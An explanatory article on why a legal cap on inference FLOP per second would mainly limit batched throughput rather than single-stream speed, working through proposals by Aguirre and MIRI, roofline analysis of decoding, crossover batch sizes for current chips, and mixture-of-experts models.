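# Why a cap on inference FLOP per second limits batched throughput more than single-stream speed

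## Rate caps and how a language model produces text

A rate cap on AI is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations per second that AI systems may perform while they run. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the cap mainly limits how many texts a machine can write at once. It slows the writing of any single text only if it is set very low, because a chip writing for one user spends most of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory or waiting for other chips rather than calculating.

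### Totals and rates

Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP is an amount, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 990 trillion FLOP/s, according to *Article II*, the definitions page of a draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A thousand H100s running at that speed for a day would perform about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. One H100, at a thousandth of the combined rate, would need nearly three years to reach the same total.

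"Flat out" is an idealization, because a chip usually performs fewer operations per second than its rated speed, which is the maximum its maker states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a mechanism to pause AI development, gives slow memory as one reason.

Most rules so far count only the total FLOP used in training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order no longer in force, required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP. None of the thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any duty to inference, which means running a finished model. That leaves a gap, because inference can partly replace training. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training*, a capability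 that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers.

The executive order, together with the Commerce Department's proposed rule for implementing it, did set a per-second threshold. Owners had to report linked clusters of chips with a combined performance above 10^20 operations per second, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The threshold applied to the hardware they owned, and they only had to report that hardware, not run it more slowly.

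A compute budget that resets at intervals is close to a rate cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers such budgets, for example 10^21 FLOP a month. Spread evenly over thirty days, that is about 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than half the rated speed of one H100. But the holder could still spend the whole budget in an hour on about 280 H100s, which a rate cap at the monthly average would forbid.

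### Proposals with a figure in FLOP/s

The most explicit proposal for a rate cap on running AI comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prevent the building of autonomous, general AI that outperforms people, and that limits on computation are the most practical way to do so. *Chapter 8* of the essay proposes that jurisdictions hosting AI systems impose a hard limit on the compute rate of AI outputs, starting at 10^20 FLOP/s, and another of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output, including training. Regulators could adjust both limits. Operators would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation.

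Aguirre equates the reporting level of 10^18 FLOP/s, very roughly, to a cluster of 1,000 H100s doing inference. The cap itself corresponds to about 100,000 H100s by the same conversion, but the conversion fits only some readings of how he defines the capped rate in the essay's *Appendix A*. He would enforce the limits through the hardware. Chips in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. A model that exceeded either cap would fall into the highest of his five risk tiers, where both training and deployment are prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap.

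He chose computation because regulators can measure it. He calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but one that is "concretely measurable and verifiable" and so can serve as a backstop. He also concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and, unless set quite low, would probably not stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society. According to the essay's summary, the caps are meant to keep AI from "being too powerful and operating too quickly". A cap in FLOP/s seems suited to the second aim, but the way language models work makes it harder to achieve. An AI system can be fast because one copy thinks quickly or because a great many copies work side by side, and these two kinds of speed use a chip's arithmetic capacity very differently.

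Other proposals use FLOP/s mostly to classify hardware. According to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has a prohibition threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s and a licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten class both as thresholds of processing speed, which in their framework determine which combinations of chips an agreement has to control. The comparison doesn't tie either figure to the output of a running model.

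The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft limits total training compute. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists monitoring above 10^22 FLOP and prohibition above 10^24, with a stricter limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model. The draft also sets a computing speed threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, to determine which clusters must move into monitored facilities, but this threshold does not cap inference. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), also from MIRI, explains that a regime built on the draft would let people keep running existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous model did exist, he thinks containing it would be far harder than preventing its training,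 because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

### From prompt to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to get a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. One trip through all the layers is called a pass. The software then picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and begins the next pass.

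The order of these passes is forced. In symbols, the model assigns a text of *n* tokens the probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

so that the odds for each token depend on all the tokens before it. After "she put the kettle on the", the next word might be "stove" or "table", and what can follow depends on which of them the software picked. Token 101 has to wait for token 100. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore ordinarily takes a thousand passes, one after another, and extra chips cannot start the later ones early. This phase is decoding.

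Unlike the answer's tokens, the prompt's tokens all exist from the start, so the computer can send hundreds or thousands of them through the layers together. This phase, called prefill, ends with the probabilities for the first token of the answer. A 2,000-token question with a 300-token answer might take one large pass for the question and the first token, then 299 small passes for the rest.

Prefill is heavy on arithmetic, while decoding is heavy on memory, and manufacturers design hardware around this difference. *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform runs the two phases on separate sets of chips. According to the post, this split gets more use out of the hardware without changing its peak FLOP/s, which is one more reason to distinguish the hardware's rated speed from the number of operations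 it performs.

Attention is the step in each layer that lets a token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Roughly, the key determines how relevant that token is to a later one, and the value holds what it contributes. Both depend only on the token itself and those before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. Serving software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. Each decoding pass therefore computes only the newest token and rereads the stored keys and values for earlier tokens, which takes much less work than processing the whole text again.

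For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, a computer without a cache would process 1,000 tokens to get the first token of the answer, 1,001 to get the second and so on, close to 625,000 in all. With a cache, it processes about 1,500. However, the cache uses more memory with every token, and each sequence needs its own cache.

A server with many users works on their answers together. It takes the sequences that are waiting for their next token and sends one token from each through the layers in the same pass. The number of sequences in the pass is the batch size. All the sequences need the same weights, so the chip can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to the whole batch. When some sequences finish, the software can admit new ones between passes. Batching doesn't speed up any individual sequence, which gets one token per pass whether it runs alone or with hundreds of others.

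### Two FLOP per active parameter

The arithmetic in all this follows a simple rule. Nearly all the weights of a model sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. When the chip multiplies a list of *n* numbers *x* by a matrix *W* with *m* rows, it computes

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

The chip uses each weight in the matrix exactly once, multiplying it by one entry of the list and adding the product to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, or about 2*mn* for the matrix. A model that uses *N* weights across all its matrices therefore needs about 2*N* FLOP per token, which is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for 70 billion weights.

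Here *N* is the number of active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. In a dense model, nearly all parameters are active. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network that sends each token to a few of them. If such a model stores 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, each token requires about 80 billion FLOP. The other 560 billion parameters take up memory but add nothing to the arithmetic for that token.

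The rule leaves out the work of comparing a new token with the cached ones, because that work uses keys and values, not weights. The omission hardly matters for short texts. A dense model of 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers per token, which are fairly typical dimensions for that size. In such a model with standard attention, each earlier token adds about four operations per number per layer (a multiplication and an addition for the key, and the same for the value), or 2.6 million FLOP in total. A thousand earlier tokens increase the computation for the next one by about 2 percent. At a little over 50,000 earlier tokens, the comparisons take as much computation as the weights do, and for very long documents the rule gives a serious underestimate.

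Each token takes about 2*N* FLOP to process, in both prefill and decoding, regardless of batch size. A prefill pass over *P* prompt tokens therefore takes about 2*NP* FLOP, and a decoding pass for *B* sequences takes about 2*NB*. Batching increases the number of tokens generated in each decoding pass.

### Single-stream speed and throughput

"Tokens per second" can therefore mean either single-stream speed, which is the number of tokens one sequence receives in a second, or throughput, which is the number the machine produces in a second for all its sequences together.

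Suppose a server runs a model with 100 billion active parameters, so each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. (The speeds here are round numbers for illustration.) With one user, the server completes 50 passes per second, so single-stream speed and throughput are both 50 tokens per second, and the server performs 10^13 FLOP/s. If 63 more users join, each pass involves more computation, and the rate drops to, say, 40 passes per second. Each user now receives 40 tokens per second, but throughput rises to 64 × 40 = 2,560 tokens per second, and the server performs about 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The server's FLOP/s has increased about fifty-fold, while the first user's speed has dropped by a fifth.

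## Why decoding one sequence leaves most of a chip's arithmetic idle

When an H100 decodes a single sequence, fetching the weights from memory takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. This spare capacity lets a server take on dozens of extra users without slowing the first one much. Engineers estimate the spare capacity with the roofline model, which compares the time a job needs for arithmetic with the time it needs for reading memory.

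### Why the chip rereads the weights for every token

The main memory of an AI chip sits in stacks beside the processor. On the H100, it holds 80 GB and delivers up to 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia. The processor also has its own faster memory, the cache, which holds only 50 MB per chip, according to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025). Erdil compares this with Llama 2 70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers. At 16 bits per weight, each layer takes up about 1.75 GB, or 35 times the size of the cache.

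So the cache can't hold even one layer. By the time a pass reaches the last layer, the chip has overwritten the weights of the first, and it must fetch all of them again for the next token. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid this by filling very large chips with fast on-chip memory. Language models soon outgrew that memory, and both companies had to add external memory (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

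### Two times, and the longer one counts

Take a job that needs *F* operations and has to read *D* bytes from memory. The chip has a rated speed of *R* FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of *M* bytes per second. At full speed, the two parts of the job take

$$T_{\text{arith}}=\frac{F}{R},\qquad T_{\text{mem}}=\frac{D}{M}.$$

An H100 needs about a millisecond for a trillion operations on 16-bit numbers. In the same millisecond it can read 3.35 GB.

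The two parts can mostly run at the same time, because the chip can fetch the next block of weights while it multiplies the current one. If they overlap perfectly, the job takes as long as the slower part. If they don't overlap at all, it takes the sum of the two. With both parts at full speed, the total time *T* therefore satisfies

$$\max(T_{\text{arith}},T_{\text{mem}})\;\le\;T\;\le\;T_{\text{arith}}+T_{\text{mem}}\;\le\;2\max(T_{\text{arith}},T_{\text{mem}}).$$

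A job with 10 ms of reading and 4 ms of arithmetic takes between 10 and 14 ms. The sum is twice the maximum only when the two times are equal. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, recommends using the maximum because it simplifies the algebra and software can usually come close to it. For a single sequence the choice hardly matters, because the arithmetic time is so short that the maximum and the sum are almost equal.

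### Arithmetic intensity and the shape of the roofline

Whether the arithmetic or the memory reading takes longer depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, *F*/*D*, which is the number of operations it does per byte it reads. The chip has a corresponding ratio, *R*/*M*, the number of operations it could perform in the time it takes to read one byte. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that this ratio is about 295 FLOP per byte for an H100 working on 16-bit numbers. A job with a lower intensity is memory bound, so the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time while data arrives. A job with a higher intensity is compute bound, and faster memory would not speed it up.

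The highest speed a job can reach, in FLOP/s, is

$$\min\left(R,\; M\times\frac{F}{D}\right).$$

The graph of this formula, with arithmetic intensity on the horizontal axis and attainable FLOP/s on the vertical axis, has two parts. The line first rises, because a job that does twice as many operations on each byte can run twice as many operations per second on the same memory. Once the line reaches the chip's rated speed, it stays flat, however high the intensity. Engineers call the corner where the two parts meet, at *R*/*M*, the ridge point.

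*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) introduced the model for the multicore processors of the time. One example compares two AMD chips with the same connection to memory. The newer chip had slightly more than four times the arithmetic speed, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 or less would gain nothing from the extra speed. Williams and colleagues then ran four scientific programs on four machines, and all 16 results stayed within the model's limits. They counted bytes from main memory and called their measure "operational intensity", because "arithmetic intensity" then referred to traffic between the processor and its cache. Work on language models now mostly uses the older term for the main-memory measure.

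### Each weight is used once

Multiplying an *m* by *n* weight matrix by one list of numbers takes two FLOP per weight, or 2*mn*. If each weight occupies *s* bytes, the chip reads *smn* bytes to get them, and the arithmetic intensity is

$$\frac{2mn}{s\,mn}=\frac{2}{s}.$$

The size of the matrix cancels out. Weights stored in 16 bits take two bytes each and give 1 FLOP per byte, 8-bit weights give 2, and 4-bit weights give 4. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) derives the 4-bit figure in the same way. The formula ignores the multiplication's input and output lists, but they are small. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix contains 67 million weights, while the two lists together contain about 16,000 numbers.

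Neither larger matrices nor better code can raise the ratio, because the chip has only one list of numbers to multiply by the weights until the software picks the next token.

Batching other users' sequences supplies more lists, so with a batch of *B*, the chip reads each weight once and uses it *B* times. The arithmetic grows to 2*Bmn* FLOP while the weights still take *smn* bytes, so the intensity rises to 2*B*/*s*, which is *B* FLOP per byte at 16 bits and 2*B* at 8 bits. Including the input and output lists lowers this slightly, from 64 to 63 for a batch of 64 with the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix at 16 bits. An H100 needs a few hundred sequences to reach its ridge point.

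How To Scale Your Model points out that the calculation depends only on how many tokens go through the weights together, whichever sequences they belong to. Prefill therefore keeps a chip busy even for one user, because processing a 2,000-token prompt uses each weight 2,000 times per read.

Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, were early to apply this reasoning to large transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They compared a "memory time" with a "compute time" for each pass and noted that loading the weights accounts for most of the memory time when batches are small and texts are short. They also ran tests with PaLM, a dense Google model with 540 billion parameters, on 64 of Google's own AI chips. Reading one prompt of 2,048 tokens took 0.29 seconds at 43 percent utilization. Writing 64 tokens for each of 64 sequences,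 with the same chips and 8-bit weights, took 1.82 seconds at 14 percent. The second job involved twice as many tokens but took about six times as long, because the chips had to load all the weights 64 times instead of once.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on one H100

Consider a dense model of 70 billion parameters with 8-bit weights. It occupies 70 GB, so it fits into the 80 GB of a single H100 with a little room to spare. (At 16 bits it would need 140 GB and at least two chips.)

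The H100's rated speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion, but according to a footnote in its data sheet, that figure assumes sparsity, and the speed is half as high without it. Sparsity here means that two of every four weights are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. An ordinary dense model doesn't have that pattern, so the right 8-bit figure for it is about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s.

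For one sequence, each token then needs

$$T_{\text{mem}}=\frac{70\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{3.35\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes/s}}\approx 20.9\ \text{ms},$$

$$T_{\text{arith}}=\frac{2\times 70\times10^{9}\ \text{FLOP}}{1.98\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}}\approx 0.07\ \text{ms}.$$

The pass takes at least 20.9 ms, so the stream gets at most 48 tokens per second. At that rate the chip performs about 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 0.3 percent of its rated speed. The roofline formula gives the same result, since 2 FLOP per byte times 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second is 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

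If the arithmetic circuits were a hundred times slower, the arithmetic would take about 7 ms, still well under the 20.9 ms of reading. The limit would stay at 48 tokens per second if the two overlapped perfectly, and fall to about 36 if they didn't overlap. Halving the memory bandwidth instead would lower the limit further, to 24.

With 64 sequences instead of one, the arithmetic takes 4.5 ms per pass, and the chip can still do it all while reading the weights. Each sequence keeps its limit of 48 tokens per second, while the limit on total throughput rises to about 3,060 tokens per second and utilization can reach 22 percent. These figures assume the texts are short enough that their KV caches don't matter.

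### Other models and other chips

A smaller model writes faster but leaves about as much of the chip idle. The highest utilization a single stream can reach is the arithmetic time divided by the memory time,

$$\frac{2N/R}{sN/M}=\frac{2M}{sR},$$

and the number of parameters *N* drops out. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) works through a model of 7 billion parameters, with 16-bit weights, on an A100, the generation before the H100. Reading its 14 GB takes about 7 ms, so one session can get about 145 tokens per second. The A100's arithmetic alone would be enough for about 22,000. This user gets three times the speed of the one with the 70-billion-parameter model, at a utilization that is still below 1 percent.

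Storing the weights in fewer bits also speeds up the stream, but it doesn't always use more of the chip's arithmetic capacity. When an H100 switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers for both storage and calculation, it reads half as many bytes and its rated arithmetic speed doubles. The reading time and the calculation time both halve, so the highest possible utilization stays at 1 in 295. If the software stores the weights in 8 bits but calculates in 16, only the reading time halves, and utilization can double to about 0.7 percent.

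The waste is less extreme on hardware with less arithmetic relative to its memory bandwidth. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five smaller devices, from a Raspberry Pi to a gaming graphics card, and put their ridge points between about 9 and 38 FLOP per byte. At 16 bits, one sequence could use at most 11 percent of the arithmetic on the device with the lowest ridge point and under 3 percent on the device with the highest. The ordinary processor in *Pipeline-Native Transformers* has a ratio of 20 FLOP per byte, so one sequence could use up to 20 percent with 4-bit weights. Single-sequence decoding is memory bound on all of these devices, but a data-center chip has far more unused arithmetic.

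The imbalance has also grown. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. Language models use much shorter numbers, so the exact factor doesn't apply to them, though the trend does. One remedy they discuss is stacking memory and processor on top of each other, which gets data to the processor faster but makes the chip hard to cool. To limit the heat, they suggest giving up some FLOP/s by running the arithmetic circuits at a low clock speed, since decoding does so little arithmetic per byte.

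### What the calculation leaves out

The 48 tokens per second is an upper bound, because the model from Williams and colleagues gives a limit that a program cannot pass and doesn't predict how close the program will come. Some of the details it leaves out hardly matter here. For instance, according to How To Scale Your Model, an H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85 percent of its claimed arithmetic speed, but that would lengthen the 0.07 ms to at most 0.09 ms.

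Reading the KV cache adds to the memory time. Singh gives the cache's size for Llama 3 70B as 327,680 bytes per token at 16 bits. A 2,000-token conversation therefore takes about 0.66 GB, which adds less than 1 percent to the 70 GB of weights. At 128,000 tokens the cache takes about 42 GB, and the model and cache no longer fit on one H100.

When a model is too large for one chip, communication between chips also takes time. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) simulated six large models on groups of four to eight B200s, a later Nvidia chip, with 128,000 tokens of context. The simulation includes much that the simple calculation omits. For batches of one to four sequences, communication and waiting for other chips took up 52 to 85 percent of the time per token, and arithmetic took 0.1 to 1.9 percent.

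The roofline model leaves out the delay each time the main processor launches another small program on the chip. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured a model of about 7 billion parameters with 16-bit weights generating a single sequence on an H100. Partly because of these delays, it ran at 27 percent of the speed that memory bandwidth would allow. Running slower also meant performing fewer operations per second, so the chip used about 0.1 percent of its rated arithmetic.

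## The batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit on current chips

An H100 running a dense model reaches its arithmetic limit at a batch of about 295 sequences, called the crossover batch size. Reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic until the batch reaches this size, after which the arithmetic takes longer and each additional sequence lengthens the pass. On newer Nvidia chips with large external memory, the crossover batch size is between about 180 and 470, depending on the number format. For mixture-of-experts models, it is in the thousands.

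### The formula for a dense model

A decoding pass for *B* sequences takes 2*NB* operations and reads *sN* bytes of weights, where *N* is the number of parameters and *s* the number of bytes per weight. On a chip with a rated speed of *R* FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of *M* bytes per second, the two parts of the pass take

$$T_{\text{arith}}=\frac{2NB}{R},\qquad T_{\text{mem}}=\frac{sN}{M}.$$

They are equal when

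$$B^{*}=\frac{sR}{2M}.$$

In this formula, the crossover batch size does not depend on the number of parameters. A larger model's weights take longer to read, but the arithmetic for each sequence grows in the same proportion, so dense models of 7 billion and 700 billion parameters have the same crossover on the same type of chip. The formula counts only the weights. Reading the KV cache adds to the memory time and so raises the crossover.

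For the 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights on one H100, reading the weights takes 20.9 ms and each sequence adds about 0.071 ms of arithmetic, so the two times are equal at 295 sequences. At that batch size, each sequence can get 48 tokens per second, and the chip produces about 14,100 tokens per second in total. With 590 sequences, the arithmetic takes twice as long as the reading, so each sequence gets 24 tokens per second and the total stays at about 14,100.

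Erdil concludes from this that an operator should batch all its requests up to *B*\* and send any surplus to another copy of the model. A pass for 100 sequences takes as long as one for 295 but yields only about a third of the tokens. A batch larger than *B*\* would slow every user without making tokens cheaper.

The crossover is also the factor by which arithmetic speed could fall before a single stream slowed down. Since *B*\* is proportional to *R*, an H100 with a tenth of its arithmetic speed would have a crossover of about 30. A batch of 295 would run ten times slower, but memory bandwidth would still limit the speed of a single stream.

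### Splitting a model over several chips

If *C* chips share one copy of the model, each reads 1/*C* of the weights and does 1/*C* of the arithmetic. Both times shrink by the same factor, so the crossover batch size doesn't change. On eight H100s, reading the weights of the model above takes 2.6 ms and the arithmetic takes 0.0088 ms per sequence, so the crossover is again at 295 sequences.

How To Scale Your Model points out that the threshold of 295 sequences applies to each copy of the weights. Eight chips that share one copy reach it with 295 sequences in total, or about 37 per chip, while eight chips that each hold a copy need 295 apiece, or 2,360 in all.

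This calculation ignores the time the chips spend exchanging intermediate results. The data they exchange grows with the batch, so larger batches don't spread this time over more users as they do the time spent loading weights. For an eight-chip H100 server, with 100 sequences per chip and lists of 10,000 numbers per token, Erdil estimates that moving the data adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange, and a pass through an 80-layer model involves well over a hundred exchanges. Operators who want fast replies may therefore choose a batch below the crossover.

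Model size also has a small indirect effect, because the formula ignores the input and output lists, which matter more when the matrix is narrow. For a square matrix 8,192 numbers wide, at 16 bits, including these lists raises the H100's crossover from 295 to about 318. Shrinking the matrices to a width of 1,024 almost doubles the crossover in an exercise from How To Scale Your Model. Large language models have wide matrices, so the formula is close enough for them.

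### Values for current chips

*R* should be the speed that chipmakers call "dense", because their higher headline speeds often assume sparsity, which ordinary models don't have. ("Dense" here doesn't refer to whether the model is dense or has experts.) In the specifications of its eight-chip HGX servers, Nvidia notes that the dense speed of its Blackwell chips at 16 and 8 bits is half the figure shown. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has a headline speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits, but Nvidia lists 35,000 trillion without sparsity. Using the headline figure would put the crossover at about 650 instead of 456.

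The table applies the formula to the dense speeds, with weights and arithmetic at the same precision.

| Chip | Precision | Dense speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Crossover batch size |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 990 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 1,980 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Nvidia GB200, per chip | 16-bit | 2,500 | 8 | 312 |
| Nvidia GB200, per chip | 8-bit | 5,000 | 8 | 312 |
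| Nvidia GB200, per chip | 4-bit | 10,000 | 8 | 312 |
| Nvidia GB300, per chip | 16-bit | 2,500 | 8 | 312 |
| Nvidia GB300, per chip | 8-bit | 5,000 | 8 | 312 |
| Nvidia GB300, per chip | 4-bit | 15,000 | 8 | 469 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8-bit | 17,500 | 19.2 | 456 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 19.2 | 456 |
| Google TPU v5e | 16-bit | 197 | 0.82 | 240 |
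| Google TPU v6e | 16-bit | 910 | 1.6 | 569 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 8-bit | 1,200 | 150 | 4 |

The GB200 and GB300 rows are Nvidia's published specifications for whole racks, divided by the 72 chips in each. The GB300 is faster than the GB200 only at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are unchanged. The B200 in eight-chip servers runs at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, a tenth slower than the GB200's chips, so with equally fast memory its crossover would be about 281.

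Nvidia has published two bandwidths for Rubin. The product page for the 72-chip rack gives 19.2 terabytes per second, while a preliminary data sheet from June 2026 gives 22. At the higher bandwidth, the crossovers drop to 398 at 8 and 4 bits and 182 at 16 bits.

The crossover more than doubled between the two generations of Google chips, because the v6e has 4.6 times the arithmetic speed of the v5e but only about twice the bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that the v6e's successor, Ironwood, came out in November 2025.

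The Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia offers alongside Rubin, keeps weights in memory on the processor itself. Based on the speeds in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*, its crossover is at a batch size of only 4. It does arithmetic faster than an H100 does at 16 bits, but it can read its memory about 45 times as fast as an H100 can. A single stream can use up to a quarter of its arithmetic speed, so a limit on arithmetic would begin to slow that stream far sooner than on an H100.

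### Why precision sometimes matters

Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves *s* and, on many chips, doubles *R*, which is why the H100 has the same crossover in both rows. For the TPU v5e, How To Scale Your Model gives 240 at 16 bits and 243 at 8 bits, a difference due to rounding.

The crossover batch size falls when the operator stores the weights in 8 bits but still calculates in 16, which is common because weights are easier to shorten than the numbers the model computes along the way. Reading the weights then takes half as long but the arithmetic takes the same time, so half as many sequences are enough to keep the chip busy. The crossover drops from 240 to 120 on the v5e and from 295 to about 148 on the H100. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, it would be about 74 on the H100.

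On Nvidia's newest chips, halving the number of bits can more than double the speed, because the company has favored short formats. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its crossover more than doubles when both weights and arithmetic move to 8 bits. The GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its crossover rises by half when both move to 4 bits. A statement such as "this chip needs 300 sequences" is therefore incomplete without the format.

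### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only the active parameters, *N*<sub>active</sub>. A large batch, however, sends tokens to practically every expert, so the chip has to read the whole model, *N*<sub>total</sub>. The arithmetic time is now 2*N*<sub>active</sub>*B*/*R* and the memory time *sN*<sub>total</sub>/*M*, which gives

$$B^{*}=\frac{sR}{2M}\times\frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}}.$$

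DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The ratio of total to active parameters is about 18, so the crossover on H100s is around 5,350 sequences. For Mixtral 8×7B, an older model, Patel and Singh list 46.7 billion total and 12.9 billion active parameters. Its ratio of 3.6 gives a crossover of about 1,070 sequences.

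Newer models have gone further in this direction. According to DeepSeek, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. That ratio of 33 gives a crossover batch size of about 9,600 on H100s if weights and arithmetic use the same precision. But the technical summary *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists 4-bit storage for most of the expert weights and 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly halves the crossover to about 4,800.

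*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) also puts the required batch in the thousands, but it multiplies by the ratio of all experts to active ones. For DeepSeek-V3, that ratio is 32 if the shared expert is excluded, because each layer with experts routes a token to 8 of 256. The ratio of all parameters to active ones is lower, at 18, because every token also uses the shared experts and the attention matrices.

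Both ratios are correct, for different parts of the model. An average expert receives one token for every 32 sequences, so it receives 295 tokens only when the batch reaches about 9,400 sequences. The attention matrices receive a token from every sequence, so they reach the arithmetic limit at a batch of 295. Between those batch sizes, arithmetic limits some steps of the pass and memory limits others. The figure of 5,350 is an average over the whole model.

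### Small batches read only some of the experts

The correction applies in full only when the batch is large enough to involve nearly all the experts. Let *q* be the ratio of all experts to active ones. If the routing network spreads tokens evenly and independently, a given sequence skips a given expert with probability 1 − 1/*q*. All *B* sequences skip it with probability (1 − 1/*q*)<sup>*B*</sup>. The expected share of experts that the chip has to read is therefore

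$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right)^{B},$$

a formula that Erdil uses to estimate memory traffic.

For DeepSeek-V3, *q* is 32. Its parameter counts imply that about 17 billion parameters are shared by all tokens and about 654 billion are in the experts that the routing network chooses among. With 8-bit weights, the formula gives the following.

| Batch size | Share of experts read | Parameters read (billion) | FLOP per byte |
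|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | 37 | 2 |
| 8 | 22% | 163 | 3.6 |
| 32 | 64% | 434 | 5.5 |
| 64 | 87% | 585 | 8.1 |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 671 | 28 |

As the batch grows from 1 to 64 sequences, the arithmetic grows 64-fold and the memory reads grow almost 16-fold. Arithmetic intensity therefore only quadruples, whereas in a dense model it would rise 64-fold. If the time for a pass depends only on the bytes read, each of the 64 users gets about a sixteenth of the speed that one user would have alone. A dense model can serve its first few dozen users with almost no loss of speed, but in a large mixture-of-experts model those users slow each other down through memory traffic rather than arithmetic. Beyond a few hundred sequences, the chip is already reading every expert, so further users slow it little until the batch nears the crossover.

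At a batch size of one, the chip reads 37 billion parameters and computes with all of them. On an H100, the arithmetic takes 1/295 of the reading time, as in a dense model. The factor of 18 therefore gives a single user no extra margin under a limit on arithmetic.

Real routing doesn't follow the formula exactly. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 used 62 percent of the experts and a batch of 64 used 95 percent. Under the formula, doubling the batch squares the share of experts left unread, so the 38 percent unread at 32 should have fallen to 14 percent at 64, but it fell to 5 percent.

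Software can also reduce the number of distinct experts that a batch needs. *BASE* (2026) caps the number the chip may fetch for a batch and chooses them so that the layer's output changes least. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* adjusts the routing so that the sequences in a batch share more experts, without retraining the model. Such methods make each pass faster at moderate batch sizes but risk changing what the model writes.

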